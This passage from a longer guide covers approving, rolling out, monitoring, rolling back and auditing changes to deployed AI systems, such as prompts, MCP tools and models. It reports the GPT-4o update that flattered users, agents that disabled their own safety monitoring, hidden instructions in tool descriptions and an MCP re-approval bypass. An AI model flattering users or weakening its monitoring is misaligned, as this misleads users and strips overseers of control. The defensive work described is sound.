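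The researchers reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fixed version, 1.3, on 29 July. In the researchers' tests of 1.3, any change to an entry, even an added space, required a new approval. GCVE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) gives the flaw two severity scores, 7.2 and 8.8 out of 10, because the assessors disagreed about how much access an attacker would need beforehand. A CISA assessment in early August recorded no exploitation.

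The shop would have the same weakness if its managers approved "release 18" by name, since someone could then raise the limit to $2,000 and keep the name. Approving the digest prevents this, but then even an added space triggers a new approval request, and people who have clicked through thirty harmless requests are unlikely to read the next one closely. Showing the old and new text side by side in each request helps a reviewer dismiss an added space in a second and stop at a new command.

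The fix also covers only the project's file. An entry in that file may start a program that updates itself or point to a server on someone else's machine. The program or server can later offer different tools while the approved entry stays the same.

### How often tools change after approval

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 that had published more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address between versions, and 40.6% had done so silently, changing the meaning or destination while every identifier stayed the same. Silent changes include rewritten descriptions, so many were probably harmless. More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations, but neither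 the registry nor a customer's software can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

These figures don't measure how often the tools themselves change, because the registry doesn't record tool definitions. They also start when a server first appears in the registry, not when a user approves it. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan goes too far in concluding from this that a typical review at installation is out of date the same day, because someone who installs a server six months after it first appears may get a stable version.

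Hidden instructions in tool descriptions, the best-known kind of deliberate attack, seem rare. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers for them and found none, though a disguised instruction could escape the scan. For most users, the likelier problem is an update made in good faith that lets a tool do more than they agreed to.

MCP does little to prevent this. *ETDI* explained in June 2025 that clients, the programs that connect a model to MCP servers, typically didn't recheck a tool's full definition after approval, so a changed tool triggered no new prompt. *MCP-38* (March 2026) found that clients still didn't alert users to changed definitions. Servers can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but these labels are hints that clients must not trust unless they trust the server (Model Context Protocol, March 2026). No client showed these labels in its approval prompts.

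The protocol's July 2026 revision makes changes easier to notice. According to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026), a client can now subscribe to notices that a server's tool list has changed. Each list comes with a limit on how long a client may treat it as fresh, and servers should return their tools in a consistent order, which makes digests easier to compare. The changelog doesn't include a rule that a changed tool needs new approval. The server sends the notices, so a dishonest server can withhold them. A proposal to tie approvals to the digests of tool definitions was still open on 1 May, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026).

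Users can act without waiting for the protocol. Kraishan recommends that clients record a server's host and package digests on first use and tell the user if they change. Suppose the refund assistant began using a courier's MCP server to track parcels. The shop could hash the server's tool list when the manager approves it, hash it again whenever the application fetches it, and block the courier's tools if the digests differ. This would catch a new tool or description, but not a change in the server's behavior that left the tool list the same.

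### Judging the evidence: the GPT-4o update

An approval can have all four parts and still be a mistake. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the decision.

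The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score used in training to encourage some responses over others. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Release 18's two edits interacted in a similar way.

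Before launch, OpenAI had four kinds of evidence:

- Its offline evaluations, run on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good.
- Its safety evaluations, which could block a launch, focused mostly on harm by malicious users.
- In a small live comparison, users seemed to like the new version.
- Some of its expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that it "felt" slightly off.

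The testers were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching related problems, but its launch process had no test for it. The company therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a vague unease, and it chose to launch.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

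OpenAI says the launch was the wrong decision. The favourable user results were weaker evidence than they looked. People tend to like agreeable answers, so thumbs-up ratings can reward flattery both during training and in a live comparison. The testers' unease deserved more weight because it didn't share that bias.

OpenAI then promised to approve model behaviour explicitly for each launch, weighing numbers and people's judgements. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could now block a launch, even when live comparisons looked good. OpenAI also planned to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle updates.

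When testers say a new model feels slightly off, the approver can delay the decision without cancelling the launch. Someone will always feel that way, and OpenAI would release very little if every such remark stopped a launch. But the approver can ask the testers for examples, have someone turn those into a quick test, and look at the result before deciding. Two days of this in April 2025 might well have exposed the problem.

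An approval record should have a field for objections and the approver's answer to each. For release 18, the fraud specialist might object that nobody knows whether the assistant can recognise claims like the 60 that staff did not approve last quarter. The operations manager might answer that only 5% of conversations will use the release in its first week. If losses then rise, the shop will know that the manager saw the risk and why they accepted it.

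### How laboratories assign release decisions

OpenAI admits that its review of general behaviour had been less formal than its review of severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Published safety frameworks cover these severe risks. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process.

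The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the deployment decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who base it on written reports about the model's capabilities and safeguards. If they choose to deploy, they first share the decision and the reports with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Both companies revise these documents, so the roles may have changed since. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they review risk assessments and safeguards when they decide to deploy a model.

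Both 2025 frameworks specify who is entitled to approve a change and require evidence before the decision. They help less with everyday changes because they focus on catastrophic harm. A model could easily pass such a review and still flatter its users into bad decisions, so OpenAI's separate promise about behaviour matters.

### Turning a rule into a gate

xAI's case shows the difference between a rule that people should get approval and software that won't proceed without it. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, studied 121 archived documents about four AI coding tools, the GitHub controls that apply to their work, and the tools' legal terms. If the shop keeps its prompt, tool manifest and policies on GitHub, it can use these controls:

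| Control | What it does | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Protected branch | Keeps changes out of the official version until enough people have approved them and the required tests pass | Approval and evidence before release |
| Designated owners | Requires review by the people responsible for the files that changed | Entitlement |
| Two-person review | Requires approval from someone other than the person who made the latest edit | Separation of duties |
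| Dismissal of old approvals | Cancels earlier approvals when someone adds a new edit | The named release |
| Deployment gate | Holds a release until a named reviewer lets it into the live environment | Scope |

For release 18, the fraud specialist would own the tool manifest and the operations manager would own the system prompt. The release changes both files, so GitHub would request a review from both people.

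These controls protect a team only if someone enables them. GitHub's documentation explains how to do so but doesn't state the defaults, and Farrag and Saber infer that all five are disabled by default. Administrators can also bypass branch protection unless someone disables that ability. Across the tools they studied, Farrag and Saber counted fifteen mechanisms that force a check before work continues. Users could turn thirteen of these on or off, or get permission to bypass them. The study covers documentation, so it doesn't show how teams configure these tools in practice.

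Some gaps appear only when controls interact. GitHub can merge a change automatically once it has the required approvals and passes the required tests. If someone with write access adds an edit after the approval but before the merge, automatic merging stays on. Unless the team has turned on dismissal of old approvals or two-person review, GitHub can merge the late edit even though the approval didn't cover it.

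File controls also can't stop someone from editing the live prompt through a provider's web page. The shop should give the credentials for the live system only to its release program, and have that program check the approval record against the digest before deploying. The shop should also store the approval record itself rather than rely on GitHub's audit log. According to Farrag and Saber, the log keeps review events for 180 days, and its documented fields for a submitted review don't include whether the reviewer approved the change or only commented.

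### Emergency approval

An emergency approval needs the same four parts as any other, in smaller form. Suppose that at 2 a.m. the assistant starts paying each refund twice. The approver is the person on call, who is entitled to switch off the refund tool. The release is the manifest without that tool, the scope is three days, and the evidence is the list of double payments and a quick check that the switch works. A second person reviews the decision the next morning.

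That review should produce a new record with its own date. If the reviewer signs the original record instead, it will look as though two people agreed at 2 a.m. If the reviewer disagrees, the new record should show the disagreement and what the shop did about it.

OpenAI's prompt edit on that Sunday night is a difficult case for the strict rule that emergency changes may only remove authority or restore an approved release. The edit would have broken that rule because it gave a misbehaving model new instructions, but it reduced the harm during the day or so that a full return to the old version took. The shop can avoid this dilemma by testing and approving a cautious fallback prompt in advance, under which the assistant sends every claim to a human. The person on call can then restore a prompt that the managers have already approved.

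### Approval without scrutiny

An approval gate can't ensure that people think about what they approve. On GitHub, automated workflows on an AI agent's changes wait by default until a person approves them, but Farrag and Saber note that someone can pass this gate by clicking without reading.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people programming with AI agents, one participant said they understood the expected output but not all of the implementation, so they "accepted the code and ran the test cases". Another accepted the agent's work because reproducing it independently would take too long. The study concludes that giving users the final approval isn't enough to make them meaningfully responsible.

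This problem predates AI agents. Farrag and Saber cite a study of 570 code review comments at Microsoft, in which 14% concerned defects and 29% code improvements. They also cite research on three open-source projects that found more defects after release in components that few people had helped review. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a recorded approval can mean very different things depending on the effort put into the review.

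Agents make the problem worse by producing changes faster than people can read them. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that, past a certain volume, reviewers keep the formal authority to decide but lose the capacity to check, so nobody has both. The paper makes an organisational argument and doesn't measure how often this happens, but it is plausible. A reviewer who has four hours a day and needs 20 minutes for each change can handle 12 changes, but if agents produce 60, the reviewer has only four minutes for each.

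Sorting changes by risk saves reviewers some time. The shop can also measure how carefully they review, for example by planting a known fault in each of 20 practice requests that can't go live and counting how many they catch. If they catch only 8, another signature from the same people is weak evidence that a release is safe.

### AI agents that write and review changes

If an employee asks an agent to raise the refund limit and then approves the agent's edit, only one person has been involved, even though the records show two accounts. Under GitHub's rules for the Copilot cloud agent, the agent can't approve or merge its own change, and where the team requires approvals, approval from the person who assigned the task doesn't count.

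Cursor offers an agent that approves changes itself. The customer sets a maximum level of risk, and the agent assesses each change and can approve those below the limit. It withholds approval if other AI reviewers have reported problems that need a human. If a change would alter the approval rules, the agent applies the old rules or, failing that, requires a human reviewer, so nobody can loosen the rules and benefit from that in the same change. Cursor's terms still make the customer responsible for evaluating its suggestions.

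An AI reviewer has time to read every line, and Anthropic's reviewer found the March bug in Claude Code once it had access to the relevant repositories. But an AI reviewer may miss the same problems as the agent that wrote the change, especially if both run on the same model. It makes sense to treat its verdict as evidence and leave high-risk decisions to a person.

For routine changes, a person with authority can give approval in advance by deciding what the reviewing agent may approve. The approval record should name that person and include digests of the rules and of the agent's configuration. Otherwise, an investigator may not be able to tell who agreed to what. Farrag and Saber found a field in GitHub's audit log that marks an action as an agent's. But Cursor's agent can run under the account of the employee who set it up, and the documentation doesn't cover whether GitHub would mark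 its approvals.

An agent also shouldn't decide for itself what it has permission to do. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. Restrictions that exist only in a conversation can also be lost. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks the agent's actions, but Farrag and Saber point to a warning in the documentation that a limit stated by the user can disappear when the program condenses a long conversation. If the shop lets an agent edit the refund assistant's prompt, it should give the agent an account that can propose changes but can't approve them, deploy them or alter the monitoring.

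## The deployed state: rollout, drift and rollback

After the shop deploys release 18, the approved release, the believed release and the serving configuration may differ. The approved release is 19ac5d. The believed release is the one staff think is running, usually because a deployment page shows it. The serving configuration is what handles a particular customer's message. Drift is a difference between the approved release and the serving configuration, and staff who look only at the deployment page can miss it for weeks.

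| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Staged rollout | Release 18 serves 5% of conversations, but the deployment page shows one release for everyone |
| Feature flag (a switch that turns part of a program on for chosen users) | A developer tests a shorter prompt on 2% of customers and forgets to switch it off |
| Cache (a stored copy that saves loading time) | One server keeps using the prompt it loaded yesterday |
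| Routing | An overloaded service sends some requests to a backup model |
| Manual fix | An engineer edits the live prompt at night without recording it, and the next release wipes out the edit |
| Change by the provider | The provider replaces the model behind a name or updates its serving software |

The staged rollout is not drift because the managers approved it, and using a backup model would not be drift if they had approved it by listing it in the manifest. A provider's change is the hardest to notice because the shop's own records stay the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) gives a recent case. On 8 October 2026, Google announced in its changelog that requests for gemini-3.7-flash now go to gemini-3.8-flash. The old name still works, and nothing in the responses reveals the switch.

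### From 5% of conversations to all of them

On 11 May, the shop's release program starts sending 5% of new conversations to release 18. It hashes each customer's account number and picks those whose hash falls in a fixed 5% of the range, so a customer who returns the next day gets the same limit. Conversations already under way stay on release 17 until they end.

The program compares the two groups over the same days. If it compared release 18 with last week's figures, a sale or a change by a provider would look like an effect of the release. It compares the share of claims paid, the average amount, transfers to staff, complaints and errors.

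For each run, the program logs the digest of the release the server loaded, which may differ from the release assigned. It also logs the returned model name, the tool calls and the outcome. A separate log records every change to the 5% share, with the time of the change and the approval for it.

Everyone goes back to release 17 if any refund exceeds $200 or if fraud losses exceed $500 in a week. The refund condition works at any scale, since a single payment can trigger it, but the fraud condition hardly works when release 18 handles only 5% of traffic. Customers made 1,000 claims between $50 and $200 last quarter, or about 77 a week, so release 18 will handle about four of them a week. Losses on those four could exceed $500 only if at least three were false. Staff do not approve about 6% of such claims, so the chance that the four include even one they would not approve is roughly one in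 five. Managers would therefore learn almost nothing about fraud from a week without losses. The threshold should also shrink with the traffic, since $500 a week across all customers corresponds to $25 at 5%.

A shadow run would provide more evidence. Release 18 would judge every claim between $50 and $200, but the application would hold back the payment and staff would decide the claim as before. The shop would get about 77 comparisons a week, including four or five claims that staff don't approve, without risking any money. But a shadow run can't show how fraudsters will react to the higher limit, because the assistant isn't yet paying anyone.

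Suppose the managers realise this on 18 May and approve a 25% share for two weeks, with a shadow run alongside, instead of moving everyone at once. Release 18 then pays or refuses about 38 of these claims itself. On 1 June, with no stop condition met, the managers approve release 18 for all customers. The shop keeps release 17 ready to deploy in case it has to roll back.

### Checking what a server has loaded

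Software can detect some drift before the model answers. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a prompt registry that stores each version of a system prompt with its hash. Every time the agent runs, software hashes the loaded prompt and compares the result with the registered hash. If the hashes differ, the software sends an alert and suspends the agent until someone reviews the change. After 1 June, a server with a stale cache would produce the hash 8f2b61 instead of the registered 3d9e07.

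During the rollout both hashes are valid, so the check has to look up which release the conversation belongs to. If it accepted either hash, it would pass a server that combined the old prompt with the new tools.

The check also misses several kinds of change:

- It covers only the prompt, so someone could raise the limit in the tool manifest to $2,000 without setting it off. The shop can fix this by hashing every item in the manifest.
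- The application may add text after the check. In the July 2025 Grok incident, the old instructions came back through upstream code, so a hash of the prompt file alone might well have matched. The shop should check the assembled instructions just before sending them.
- Someone who can edit both the prompt and the registry can make them agree.
- The provider's own system message, model and serving software are out of reach.

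Suspending the whole agent is also a heavy response to one stale cache. The shop could take only the affected server out of use and send that server's open claims to staff.

Narayanan and Nagaraj add a check on behaviour. Software converts the agent's written reasoning in each run into a list of numbers, then measures how far the average of the latest 100 runs has moved from the average of 500 validation runs. A moderate distance triggers a human review, and a distance of more than 1.5 times the threshold takes the agent offline.

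This threshold has to account for group sizes, because the chance variation between two averages depends on them. The monitor compares groups of 500 and 100 runs, so the variation is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100, or 0.012. Splitting the 500 validation runs in half and comparing the averages gives a threshold that is too low, because the variation is then proportional to only 1/250 + 1/250, or 0.008. In a simulation, a threshold set this way wrongly flagged about 90% of healthy agents in the top risk tier. Resampling groups of the right sizes solved the problem. The simulation used artificial data, so nobody knows yet how well the monitor works on real reasoning.

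### Three faults behind one model name

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces a decline in the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025 to three faults in the servers and software that run its models. Customers could have checked every hash in their own manifests during that time and found nothing wrong.

On 5 August, about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 began going by mistake to servers meant for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent many more requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%.

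The routing was also "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server was likely to reach it again on the next message. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A fault that affects a small share of requests can therefore affect a much larger share of users. Few requests were misrouted for customers who reached Claude through other companies, with a peak of 0.18% of requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

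On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. As a result, the software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

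The third fault involved a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a chip. To pick a token, the software must find the most probable candidates across several chips. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit ones, so they could rank different tokens highest, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. On 26 August 2025, it deployed what it believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround.

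But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, depending on the batch size and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that this affected Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported similar problems, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though it never reproduced the bug there. It then switched to an exact method, which is slightly slower.

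None of this was visible in the model's name, because a snapshot name identifies the weights and the faults were in the software around them. Of two identical requests for Sonnet 4 sent a minute apart, one could reach a healthy server and the other a faulty one.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can succeed despite a bad token. The results were also noisy, and each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic also tries changes on small "canary" groups of users before a full release, but these trials didn't expose the faults either.

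Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Such tests can detect misrouting because they pass through the same routing as customers' messages, whereas a test on a correctly configured server can't. But if 0.8% of requests are misrouted, 100 independent test requests have only a 55% chance of including at least one that reaches a wrong server, and one poor answer in 100 wouldn't stand out. Each test should start a new conversation, because sticky routing could otherwise send them all to one healthy server. The provider should also compare results between groups of servers, because a fault that disappears in the overall average may be obvious within the group where it occurs.

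InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a reader, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks on individual pieces of code). His criticism is fair for the compiler fault, since a test that the most probable token always survives is an obvious one to write. But that test would have had to run at many batch sizes to find the bug, and it couldn't have detected the misrouting.

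### Detecting a change from outside

Customers can't inspect a provider's servers, but they can send the same prompts at different times and compare the answers. Facchini did this with gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, a dated OpenAI snapshot. In September 2025 and again a year later, the model judged one start-up pitch 5,400 times while the founder's name, gender and university varied. It offered founders from elite universities an average of €16,950 more in the first run and €12,966 more in the second. The overall pattern of effects differed significantly between the two runs, although the prompts were byte-for-byte identical. A third run five weeks later found no further change.

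The cause is uncertain. The 2025 run didn't save the model name returned with each response, so only the program's code shows which model it called. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that these changes can alter the output of an unchanged model.

Few customers would repeat 5,400 calls every day, but cheaper tests exist. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that asks a model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models choose some options more often than others, and the most common choices differ between models. The test compares 50 answers to each of five prompts with a stored reference of 1,000 answers per prompt, then combines the five comparisons into one result. It is meant to catch resellers that substitute a cheaper model, but the shop could use the same method to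 compare a model's current answers with its past ones.

Some services also return token probabilities, which carry more information than the chosen token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token, and average the logarithms of the probabilities over several requests. These values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the test asks whether the averages have moved further than random regrouping of the samples would explain. It can detect a model after a single step of fine-tuning. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. (An endpoint is an address at which one provider serves one model.)

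*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gets close to the same sensitivity from text alone. It uses prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely output at a temperature of zero. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time. If an unchanged model returns one of the two tied tokens at random, three answers will all match a quarter of the time, so a single prompt would raise many false alarms. The method therefore averages over five prompts. The researchers found usable prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints.

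In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) send 800 short requests per check and add up the evidence from successive checks. They ran a model on their own server and made five kinds of change to it, one at a time. The table compares the four methods. AUC is the probability that a changed model scores higher on the test than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

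| Method | Detection | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing from a list | Over 99.5% correct decisions for four models | Set at about 5% per test | $0.003 to $0.048 per test |
| Token probabilities | AUC 0.915 | Unknown on live services | $0.14 a year, hourly |
| Tied tokens | AUC 0.90 | Unknown on live services | $2.20 a year, hourly |
| 800 short requests | Four changes at the next check; a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6 after 18 checks | None in the trials described | Not reported |

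Older methods are much more expensive. In the 2025 comparison, a test based on algebra questions reached an AUC of 0.878 for $332 a year, and one based on longer text samples reached 0.670 for $146.

The 99.5% figure is an average over 15 substitute models and one honest case, so a test that caught every substitute could score 99.5% and still wrongly reject the honest model 8% of the time. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a customer who tested every hour would get 438 false alarms a year. Accumulating evidence over several checks avoids this but delays detection of small changes, which is why the temperature change took 18 checks to show up.

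On live services, Chauvin and colleagues raised an alarm only when a measurement was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints, 34 of them in open-weight models, which anyone can download and serve. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details, and two never replied. The tied-token test found eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. A public changelog confirmed that one of these occurred when Together AI redirected one Mistral model to another. Parasail, another provider, confirmed a change that Leshin and colleagues had found, saying it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Most suspected changes remain unconfirmed, so nobody can calculate the false-alarm rate in live use.

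An alarm also doesn't show what changed. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and altered only its settings or instructions. With DeepSeek's model, the test reported a difference at least 99% of the time after even a moderate change, such as asking for answers in a structured format. The test may also miss a small misrouting fault, because if 0.8% of requests are misrouted, only about two of the 250 test requests will be.

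To keep providers from giving test prompts special treatment, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) calls for prompts that look like ordinary traffic. A lone "x" does not. Provider rules that are not aimed at tests can also break them. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for some models accessed through OpenRouter, so the one-token request no longer worked there. *You've Changed* (2025) suggests that developers share the work of collecting samples through community-run observatories, which would spare each small customer the cost.

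After an alarm, the shop should rerun its refund tests, because a shift in the model's favourite colour may have no effect on refunds. Those tests can also miss changes in behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a small reasoning model that its author fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked normal even when three-quarters of the training data was harmful, but with reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. If the shop sometimes reduces reasoning effort to save money, it should test at both settings.

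If the grader is a hosted model, it can also drift. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendations, logs the grader's identity and average scores for every run and compares them with earlier baselines. A sudden jump in scores may come from the grader, so the shop should regrade some old conversations before attributing the change to the assistant.

### Restoring a whole release

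To roll back, the shop redeploys release 17's entire manifest, 7be4f2. It shouldn't reverse only the edit it suspects, because lowering the tool's limit alone, for example, would make the limit inconsistent with the prompt. A full rollback also doesn't require anyone to know the cause. Anthropic reversed its change on Sonnet 4 without reproducing the bug. A rollback may still take time, as when OpenAI needed about a day to withdraw its GPT-4o update.

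Release 17 can be restored only while its model is available. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 three months later, although it promises six months' notice for generally available models in its documentation. OpenAI allows itself to give shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it gave no reason here. Mistral also gave three months' notice instead of six for one of its models. These were the only two cases in which Facchini could compare a company's policy with its practice.

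Another host may offer a model for longer. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September. The shop could use that extra time, but it would need to run its tests first because hosts differ in their filters and numerical precision. A safer plan is to keep an approved fallback release ready, with release 17's prompt and tools but a newer model.

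Rolling back code can be dangerous if the newer release changed the data format. If that release stored refund amounts in cents, the older code would read a stored refund of $40 as $4,000. Engineers usually avoid this by having the new release write both formats for a while. Once they drop the old format, they can't roll back without converting the data.

Redeploying a manifest also leaves the assistant's memory unchanged. Saved conversations would still mention the $200 limit, and any lessons stored for all customers would remain. The shop could restore the memory from a backup, but that would also delete harmless entries, such as the preferences of customers who wrote in last week. If each entry records the digest of the release that created it, staff can find the entries written under 19ac5d and remove only those that depend on the higher limit.

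Actions outside the system are the hardest to reverse. If release 18 paid 30 false claims of $150 each, redeploying release 17 would not bring back the $4,500. Staff could at least use the run manifests to find every refund above $50 that release 18 paid or promised. They could then ask the bank to recall suspicious payments and write to customers whose promised refunds are still pending. The shop would have to decide whether to honour those promises, since the assistant can't pay them itself under the old limit.

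A rollback can cause new harm if it interrupts a task. Suppose release 18 sends a $40 refund, and the shop rolls back to release 17 before the application records it. Release 17 finds the claim still open and pays it again. To prevent this, the application can give each refund an identifier before sending it, and the payment service can reject any identifier it has already processed.

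## Audit: reconstructing and checking what ran

Staff may have to explain a refund months after the assistant paid it. Suppose that on 9 September the shop's accountant notices that a customer received two $180 refunds for one broken coffee machine. An employee paid the first on 20 May and the assistant paid the second on 21 May. The accountant wants to know why the assistant paid and who had allowed it to.

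### The run manifest behind one refund

Staff take the refund's identifier from the bank statement and use it to find the run manifest, the record of that one execution.

| Entry | Run of 21 May, 15:42 |
|---|---|
| Release the server loaded | 19ac5d (release 18) |
| Reason for that release | The customer's account falls in the 25% share |
| Model | Snapshot name requested, name returned, identifier of each response |
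| System prompt, hashed just before sending | 3d9e07 |
| Customer's message | The coffee machine arrived with a cracked tank |
| Passages retrieved | Rule on damaged goods, version 6 |
| First tool call | Look up the order: price $180, delivered 18 May, earlier refunds "none" |
| Status of that lookup | Order found; refund history timed out |
| Second tool call | Refund $180 |
| Permission check | $180 is within the $200 limit: allowed |

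The service that stores past refunds had timed out and the application had entered "none" instead, so the order record wrongly showed no earlier refund. Given that record and the rule on damaged goods, the model's call for $180 made sense.

Song's method guards against this mistake. It gives each piece of required evidence one of four statuses: resolved, empty match, lookup error or stale. Software may never turn a lookup error into a default such as zero or "none", and the agent has to hold back or pass the case to a person. If the shop's log had recorded only "none", the investigator couldn't have told whether the lookup had failed or the customer had no earlier refunds.

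The fault is in the application code, which is the same in releases 17 and 18. Release 18 made the fault more expensive, because release 17 would have sent the $180 claim to a human, who might have spotted the first refund. Returning to release 17 would limit each double payment to $50 but leave the fault in place. Staff can find every affected customer by searching the other run manifests for a history lookup that timed out and was followed by a payment.

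To find out who allowed the payment, the investigator looks up 21 May in the rollout log. The 25% share began on 18 May, and the log entry links to that day's approval record. It shows that the operations manager and the fraud specialist approved 19ac5d for 25% of conversations until 1 June. The approvers, release and dates are all correct. They approved a release that could pay up to $200 without human approval, so nobody approved this particular payment. The evidence they relied on included a test that sent the same refund call twice, but no test of a failed lookup.

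The run manifest records what the model received and produced, but doesn't fully explain why it issued the refund. If the model also wrote a reason, that reason is another output and may not describe the actual cause. A better test is to rerun the conversation 20 times with the false entry, "none", and 20 times with the true history. If the assistant pays every time in the first set and once in the second, the false entry very probably caused the payment. The shop should run this test soon, while the provider still offers the snapshot.

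### From the request to production, and back

The accountant's question started from a payment, but an auditor can also start from a change request and follow it through the manifest, tests, approval and rollout log to the servers. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prototype log suited to this, in which every event carries identifiers for its model, dataset and deployment. An auditor can filter the log for all the approvals behind one production environment.

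An auditor who works forward from change requests will miss changes that nobody requested. To find those, the auditor has to capture what a server is running, or pick a past run, and look for its approval.

| Problem | From request to production | From production to approval |
|---|---|---|
| Release 18 went out without its fraud test | Found | Found, if the auditor also checks the evidence |
| Managers approved a security fix that nobody deployed | Found | Missed, because the older release has an approval too |
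| An engineer edited the live prompt at night | Missed | Found |
| A forgotten switch gives 2% of customers another prompt | Missed | Found only if the sample includes one of them |

Software can compare the digest of every run with the list of approved releases, so the 2% need not be missed. People can read a small random sample of runs for problems that digests can't reveal. If 5% of runs have a problem, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

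These checks rely on the application to record its own behaviour correctly. The auditor should therefore capture a few requests as they leave the servers and hash them independently. Outside records can reveal runs that left no manifest. If the bank lists 412 automatic refunds for a week and the shop has run manifests for 409, something paid three refunds without leaving a record. The auditor can similarly check the number of model calls against the provider's invoice.

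### Logs that reveal tampering

The engineer who edited the prompt at night may also be able to edit the log. A hash chain makes this harder to hide. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposed system for controlling what agents may do, gives each log entry a number and a hash computed as follows:

hash of entry *i* = SHA-256(hash of entry *i* − 1, *i*, contents of entry *i*)

If someone alters entry 500, its contents no longer match its hash. If they recompute that hash, entry 501 no longer matches it. A program checks the chain from the start and reports where it first breaks, and whether an entry is missing, altered or linked to the wrong predecessor.

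Someone with full control of the log can still recompute every hash from entry 500 onward, or cut off the most recent entries, and leave a chain that passes the check. The shop can make such tampering detectable by regularly sending the latest hash to someone outside its control. If it sends one every hour, an intruder can rewrite at most the last hour of entries unnoticed.

The choice of outsider depends on who might be in a dispute. AWS protects its customers' CloudTrail logs with digests, but as *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out, relying on them means trusting AWS, so they don't help in a dispute with AWS. *Mandato* (2026) has an outside service timestamp batches of entries. Its planned version would use a provider qualified under EU law, whose timestamps and seals carry a legal presumption of integrity.

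If the application had logged the failed lookup as "none", though, the chain would have preserved the error perfectly.

### How long to keep a run

The shop's run manifests contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, which data protection law generally doesn't let a company keep indefinitely. This is a harder problem than storage, which is rarely an obstacle. At 500 conversations a day and 50 kilobytes each, the manifests would take up about 9 gigabytes a year.

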